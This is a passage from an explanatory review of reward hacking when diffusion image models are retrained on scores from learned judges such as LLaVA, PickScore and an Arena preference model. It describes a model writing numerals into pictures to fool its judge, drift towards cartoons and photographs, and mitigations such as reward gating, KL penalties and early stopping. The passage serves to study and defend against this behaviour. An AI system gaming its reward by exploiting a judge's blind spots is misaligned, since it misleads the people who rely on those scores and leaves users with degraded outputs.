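CLIPDraw's habit of writing words from the prompt into its drawings returned in 2023, in a model trained without CLIP's gradient. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, retrained Stable Diffusion using scores from LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words. LLaVA wrote a short description of each picture, and a language model called BERT measured how similar that description was to the prompt. The similarity $r$ served as the reward, and training followed

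$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\Big]$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $x_0$ the finished picture and $\theta$ the image model's weights. Each denoising step becomes more likely in proportion to the reward that the finished picture earned. The gradient passes through the image model only. LLaVA contributes a number, and the program never computes how a small change to the picture would alter it.

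In one experiment, the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, and the model learned to write text resembling the number into the picture instead of drawing that many. LLaVA's descriptions matched the text. Through trial and error, the model had found the typographic attack that OpenAI's researchers had demonstrated on CLIP with handwritten labels. Classifier-free guidance keeps a judge's gradient away from the generator, but this gives no protection once somebody trains the generator on a judge's scores.

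The same method also produced real improvement. Stable Diffusion had never successfully drawn "a dolphin riding a bike" before, but learned to by training on other animals. It also improved on animals and activities that weren't in the training prompts. Nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons, though nobody had asked for this. Black and colleagues suggest that LLaVA may recognize simple cartoons more easily, or that the original training data mostly showed animals doing such things in cartoons. They left the study of overoptimization to future work.

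### Several judges, early stopping and a pull towards the original

Programmers who retrained image models ended up adopting many of the same precautions as earlier notebook users. The closest successors to CLIP guidance are methods such as ReFL and DRaFT, which use the gradient of a preference judge to update the image model's weights. Hong and colleagues, reviewing this work, note that models trained with DRaFT lost variety and developed visual patterns specific to the judge. Other researchers suspected that access to the gradient made the problem worse and switched to reinforcement learning. Results from the number-writing model suggest that this helps less than they hoped.

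Disco Diffusion users had combined several CLIP models, hoping their flaws would cancel out. Hong and colleagues combined HPS with the object detector and got steadier, more moderate gains, but the oversaturated colours and impossible shapes remained. Ban and colleagues found that combining PickScore, HPSv2 and the CLIP score gave the worst results of all in Gemini's comparisons. PickScore and HPSv2 both started as CLIP models, so they probably have flaws in common. Adding a different kind of judge worked. A language model turned each prompt into yes-or-no questions, and a second model answered them from the picture. On average, about 18 questions per prompt checked for requested content and about three more checked for unwanted additions.

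Even the combined target left loopholes. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of their best early version and found two habits, garbled writing that nobody had requested and a drift towards photographs when the prompt asked for an illustration. They built a detector for each. Rewarding the model for passing the detectors worked badly, because passing became another target. Instead, they used a detection to cancel any reward from the preference judge:

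$$\bar z=z-v\max(z,0)$$

Here $z$ is the preference score, rescaled so that an average picture gets 0, and $v$ is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. A faulty picture's score drops to 0 if it was 1.2, but doesn't change if it was −0.5. With the Arena judge, Gemini chose the resulting pictures over the original's 63.5% of the time, compared with 52.6% when pictures earned a reward for passing the detectors.

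People voting blind on Arena confirmed that the whole method helped. FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,202 after the researchers averaged the weights of versions trained with and without the detectors. By the usual formula for such ratings, the new version would win about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. Ideogram-4, trained without the detectors, gained about 20 points, which implies a win rate of roughly 53%.

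Stopping early is simpler. VQGAN+CLIP users chose a number of rounds, and modern researchers save several versions of a model and keep the best. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) correctly objects that this halts training before it collapses but leaves the cause in place. However, Gao and colleagues found that a more elaborate precaution, subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model, had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

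In theory the penalty should do more than that. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $b$ is the weight of the penalty, the best possible retrained model is

$$\pi(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/b}$$

A picture that the original model would never make has $\pi_0(x)=0$, and no score can raise its probability above zero. Rare pictures can still become common, since a lead of 5 in $r/b$ makes one picture 148 times more likely relative to another. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, argue that practical methods lose this protection. These methods train the model to reconstruct preferred pictures better and rejected ones worse, and pushing it away from rejected pictures can leave it unable to make realistic ones. They add a term that keeps the model close to the preferred pictures, similar to the notebooks' penalty for leaving a starting image. They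 also warn that the damage is harder to notice with a judge like PickScore, because the pictures may still look good.

Another option is to replace the judge during training. Suppose researchers train a new judge on fresh preferences $k$ times, and the model moves a distance of $d/k$ each time. If the constants in the formula of Gao and colleagues stay the same, the final gold score is $\beta d\log k$ higher than with a single judge over the same total distance. They hadn't tested this prediction. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) uses a related idea, an adversarial reward similar to the discriminator in a GAN. Its pictures won 70% of comparisons on image quality against an earlier method that used PickScore, though optimizing PickScore still tended to reduce quality somewhat.

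### Where the comparison breaks down

Results from 2026 show that optimizing against a judge trained on human preferences can also fail. The Arena judge learned from about 5 million human choices between pictures, yet training on it alone made FLUX.2-dev worse at following prompts. This counts against blaming the failures of 2021 on the use of CLIP, which its makers never trained to measure quality. The choice of judge does affect the kind of failure, though. Without random views, the CLIP score could reward patterns that people couldn't see at all, while the faults reported in models trained on preferences are mostly visible exaggerations of things people like, such as strong colour, sharp detail and human figures.

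A more serious difficulty is that whether a picture failed depends partly on taste. Crowson and colleagues wrote that they weren't mainly trying to make realistic pictures, and that many prompts required giving up realism. Pictures made with their method appeared on the covers of academic journals, hung in galleries and sold for thousands of dollars. A low score for realism from a retrieval model or an FID measurement doesn't count against a picture whose maker wanted something strange, and some users may have liked the stray words and extra sailboats. Other results were clearly unwanted, such as the same dog in a slightly different colour when the user had asked for a cat. The artists' successes are weak evidence about what the optimizer did by itself, because they were selected by people who had thrown away many other pictures.

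The largest difference is between optimizing one picture and retraining a model. A VQGAN+CLIP run changes a single latent for a few hundred rounds, so a trick that raises the score only has to work on that picture, and the user can look at the result and discard it. Ban and colleagues' model made 172,800 pictures from a pool of 10,000 prompts in 150 rounds of training, so a trick had to raise the score on many of them before the model would learn it. This favours general changes, such as adding text or making everything look like a photograph, over patterns tailored to one image. Once the model has learned such a change, it affects everyone who uses the model.

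Gao and colleagues' curves also don't apply directly to the notebooks, because their $d$ compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs, and a single latent following a gradient has no such probabilities. The published evidence for the notebooks is mostly finished pictures, which can't show whether quality peaked partway through a run and then declined. A direct test would be to save the picture every 50 rounds, for a few hundred prompts, and ask people which version they prefer.
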